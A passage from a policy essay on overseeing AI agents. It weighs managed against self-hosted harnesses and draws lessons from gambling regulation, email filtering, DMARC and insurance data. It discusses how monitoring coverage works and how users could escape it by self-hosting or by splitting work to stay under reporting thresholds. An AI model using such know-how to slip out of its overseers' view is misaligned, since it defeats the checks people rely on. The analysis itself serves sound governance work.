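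All of this depends on *r*, which is a guess. Fully self-hosted tasks make up half of all harmful tasks once their share of tasks reaches 1/(1 + *r*), which is 20% if *r* is 4. For that to happen, *r* would have to be 9 in the managed-heavy mix but only about 1.9 in the local-heavy mix.

Insurance claims offer a rough check. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* reports that in 2024, the cyber insurer's customers who ran a VPN (a gateway for remote staff) on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud VPN or none. But this ratio doesn't measure who causes harm, and firms with old equipment may be careless in other ways.

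At-Bay's 2023 email figures suggest a smaller effect. According to Mohave County's *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023*, users of Microsoft Exchange, which companies typically run themselves, had 55% more incidents than average. Google Workspace users had 54% fewer claims than average and a third as many as Microsoft 365 users, which puts Microsoft 365 about 38% above average. So the gap between the two managed services was far larger than the gap between Microsoft's managed and self-run products.

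Deliberate misuse needs a separate estimate because criminals can choose a setup that no provider monitors. If *r* is 10, fully self-hosted agents account for 53% of harmful tasks in the managed-heavy mix and 84% in the local-heavy one. Weaker local models would reduce these figures somewhat.

A party that receives a call may also fail to recognise the harm. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that violations such as leaking data lie in sequences of actions, not in single ones. Suppose harness providers, who have the whole session record, recognise 60% of the harmful tasks that reach them, and model providers, who check each call separately, recognise 30%. In the managed-heavy mix, harness providers would catch 35% of all harmful tasks and model providers 21%. In the local-heavy mix, harness providers would catch 8% and model providers 10%. A regulator that had to choose between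 them would therefore have to guess which mix will occur.

### How oversight changes the mix

Oversight can change where agents run. If rules make managed platforms slow, expensive or intrusive, some users will host their own agents, leaving fewer on the platforms. Liability or insurance could push users back to the platforms. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for agents, so a regulator has to look to other markets for evidence.

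Dutch online gambling is a useful case because licensed sites, which the state supervises, compete with unlicensed ones. In October 2024 the Netherlands limited net deposits at each licensed site to €700 a month, or €300 for players under 24, unless the player could show they could afford more. Licensed sites' revenue fell 14%, from €697 million in the second half of 2024 to €600 million in the first half of 2025. The regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, attributes the fall to the new protection rules.

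Displacement can explain only part of that fall, since the rules were meant to reduce losses. Some players also stayed with licensed sites but opened accounts at more of them. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026) shows that accounts in use rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million a month during 2025, while the number of players did not rise. Companies could similarly divide their agents' work among providers to stay under each one's reporting threshold.

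In late 2025, about one in ten online gamblers used an unlicensed site in a given month, yet licensed sites took only about 53% of the money. SBC News' *KSA chair warns of black market activity* (2026) gives 56% for the start of 2025. Licensed revenue was flat that year, so if these shares are right, unlicensed revenue grew from roughly €470 million to €530 million per half-year. Similarly, a survey could find that most people who use agents run them on managed platforms, even if the heaviest users run theirs elsewhere.

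These figures are weak. The count of players comes from a panel with about 300 gamblers, and the money estimate comes from Google search volumes. The regulator removed three operators from the search data because it suspected manipulation.

The Netherlands also raised its gambling tax, from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026) finds no sign that this strongly affected online revenue, and notes that the licensed share was already falling before the first increase. It also warns that nobody can separate the tax's effects from those of the other changes. Still, the contrast suggests that limits on what customers may do drive more of them away than costs on operators do.

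For agents, 14% is a reasonable upper estimate of how much displacement one strict rule would cause over half a year, though not a firm limit. Moving an agent takes more effort than opening another gambling site, which should make displacement smaller. But self-hosting is legal, so no authority would be trying to stop it.

The effect of a rule on managed platforms depends more on which users leave than on how many. Suppose a rule raises the share of harmful tasks that the platforms catch from 40% to 60%. If 14% of those tasks move to self-hosted agents, the platforms still catch 52% of the original number, which is better than before the rule. If harmful users are three times as likely to leave, 42% of the tasks move and the platforms catch only 35%, which is worse than before. The rule breaks even when one-third of the harmful tasks move.

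Criminals do seem to move this readily. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) found that none of its ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email, and it partly credits better filtering by email providers. VPNs rose from 38% of ransomware entry points in 2023 to 73% in 2025. Attackers moved from email, which a few specialists watched, to VPNs, which companies often maintain themselves.

Insurers are already trying to push customers toward managed services. At-Bay's *6 key findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* tells companies to replace on-premises VPN equipment with cloud services, because a provider can patch every customer at once. An insurer could also charge more to cover a self-hosted agent harness, or refuse to cover one that nobody monitors. At-Bay doesn't report how many customers followed its advice, so the size of this effect is unknown.

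If many users left managed platforms, lawmakers might try to restrict the software itself. This is already a worry with age checks on websites, which people can avoid with a VPN. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports that some lawmakers are discussing VPN bans, and that a proposed California law would cover every operating system, including Linux, which is open source. The equivalent for agents would be restrictions on open-weight models and open-source harnesses, which would also affect the many people who use them for good reasons.

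A less drastic option is to work through suppliers that users need whether or not they use a managed platform. According to SoloAzar's *Annual report 2025 protecting against gambling harm in Netherlands*, the Dutch regulator disrupts unlicensed sites through payment firms, hosting companies, internet providers and software makers. Self-hosted agents also need payment firms and code hosts.

### Two precedents from email

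Even organisations that kept their own mail servers came to route their mail through outside companies, such as Proofpoint, that inspect and filter it. Liu and colleagues found that in June 2021, five such companies received the mail of about 18% of US government domains and about 7% of popular domains.

Organisations with managed mail buy filtering too. In *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024), 75% of the organisations sampled used an outside filter, although many phishing messages still got through.

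A similar service could check the tool calls of self-hosted agents without anyone moving a harness. If the online shop had sent its agent's outgoing requests through a security company, that company would have blocked the tampered package's connection to an unknown server. Companies would probably pay for this, as they do for mail filtering, because it protects them.

The comparison has two limits. Inbound mail normally enters through one public address, while an agent can act through many connections, and the filter covers only the ones the company routes through it. Mail filters also protect the customer from outsiders. A company has less reason to pay for a filter that protects other people from its own agents, and would probably do so only if the law or an insurer required it.

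The other precedent is DMARC, a standard against forged email. A domain's owner publishes a record specifying whether receiving servers should deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail authentication. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders to have such a record. Google applies the rule to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced stricter enforcement, including permanent rejections, from November 2025.

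The rules had a large effect. In *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Valimail, which sells email authentication, cites Google's figures of a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. The rules applied whether the sender rented its mail service or ran its own server, because the receiver enforced them. A code host or a payment firm could set conditions for agents in the same way, starting with the busiest accounts.

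Yet many senders did only the minimum that Google and Yahoo had asked for, which was to publish a DMARC record. Berezin counted 458,467 popular domains with a record in July 2026, of which only 46.9% fully enforced a policy of quarantine or rejection. About 91,000 had published almost the same bare record, requesting no action from receivers and no reports. Sean Kamath, the hobbyist with two family mail servers, fears that a stricter policy would worsen his delivery problems and has no time to read the reports.

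The US government asked its own agencies for more. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, issued in October 2017, ordered them to publish a record within 90 days and, within a year, to start rejecting messages that failed. SecurityWeek (2018) reported that 851 of the 1,144 federal domains that one security firm tracked (74%) were doing so by the deadline. Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) gave another firm's count of just over 50%, up from 4% a year earlier. Compliance was much higher among domains that sent no email, where a strict policy can't block anything useful.

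Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, puts federal compliance with the order at over 99% and concludes from earlier studies that a binding mandate on a defined group is the best predictor of rapid adoption. A government has more power over its own agencies than over a million private domains, so private companies would probably comply more slowly. The choice of target also matters. A rule that requires companies to show that they can stop an agent within five minutes is harder to satisfy on paper than one that requires them to keep an agent log, since many logs go unread.

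### The case for and against relying on a few platforms

The best argument for concentrating oversight is that a few specialists can do it well for everyone. A provider can compare activity across thousands of customers, and a regulator can inspect five companies much more thoroughly than fifty thousand. The disappearance of email from At-Bay's ransomware claims shows how well central filtering can work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that without visibility, consumers are unlikely to trust agents with important work and policymakers can't be sure that agents are safe.

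Critics reply that when a few platforms dominate, a problem at one can affect everyone. Berezin warns that an outage, a filtering change or a policy decision at Google or Microsoft affects the whole email system. A managed agent platform would carry more risk than a mail provider, because it may hold credentials that let agents change other companies' systems.

But self-run equipment can also fail at many companies at once. In 2025, SonicWall devices were involved in 55% of At-Bay's ransomware cases where attackers got in through remote access. Each company ran its own device, and one criminal group attacked them in bulk. Self-hosted harnesses that share open-source code would have the same weakness. Only 14% of At-Bay's cyber claims began with a customer's vendor or client, and these cost $145,000 on average, compared with $433,000 for claims that began with remote access. But vendor losses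 vary a lot, and 2025 had no event like the 2024 ransomware attack on CDK Global, whose software many American car dealers used.

The surveillance objection is harder to answer. Platforms that can spot a criminal across many sessions can also learn what a law firm, a newspaper or a union is working on. Leaving the logs with customers only partly solves this.

Private power is a related problem. Google and Yahoo improved email for most people, but no legislature voted on their rules, and small senders had nowhere to appeal. A company that both sells agents and decides which agent behaviour is suspicious would have similar power over other people's work, and a commercial interest in how it used that power. In their defence, Google and Yahoo acted after years of slow voluntary adoption, and governments might have taken much longer.

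Foreign jurisdiction is the hardest drawback for a country to reduce. Liu and colleagues point out that US law can compel a provider operating in the United States to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is and whatever the customer's nationality. A European regulator that relied on American platforms for its oversight would also depend on American law and politics for access to the evidence. Domestic providers would help, but they would make it harder to compare activity across many customers.

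On balance, the risk of shared failure is a weak reason to avoid managed platforms, because self-hosting doesn't remove it. The power of private companies and foreign jurisdiction are better reasons not to make those platforms the only place where agents are overseen. Better engineering can't solve either problem, and a country that has built its whole oversight system around a few foreign companies will have little bargaining power if those companies change their terms.

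### An order of decisions

A regulator can start with the measures that depend least on the mix:

1. Decide which harms matter most, and do the coverage sums separately for accidents and deliberate misuse.
2. Ask banks, code hosts and other services where an agent can do serious damage to identify who is responsible for high-volume automated accounts. This works wherever the agent runs.
3. Require whoever operates the harness to keep a session record if the agent can move money, change live systems or read sensitive data. The duty should be the same for managed and self-hosted agents, so that nobody can avoid it by moving.
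4. Require model providers to look for misuse, report serious incidents and give companies that build agents the information they need. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act expects those companies to ensure oversight but will probably leave them without enough information about the model.
5. Test results, with deadlines. An inspector can ask a company to stop an agent or reconstruct what it did last Tuesday.
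6. Survey the mix every year. If fully self-hosted agents approach 20% of tasks, shift money from inspecting platforms to outside services and employers.

A company controls its own mix, so it should first set up the protections that would survive a move:

1. List what each agent's credentials allow, then remove what it doesn't need. A spending limit at the bank works with any harness.
2. Restrict which addresses the sandbox can reach.
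3. Keep a copy of the session record that the company can read without the provider's help.
4. Practise stopping the agent, including at night. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that two-thirds of attacks by the ransomware group Akira came at night or on weekends.
5. Only then choose who runs the harness. A company that can't patch within days and has nobody on call should usually rent one. If it has the staff, or its work is too secret to share, it can reasonably run its own.
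6. Before signing with a provider, check which country's law applies and how long it would take to leave.
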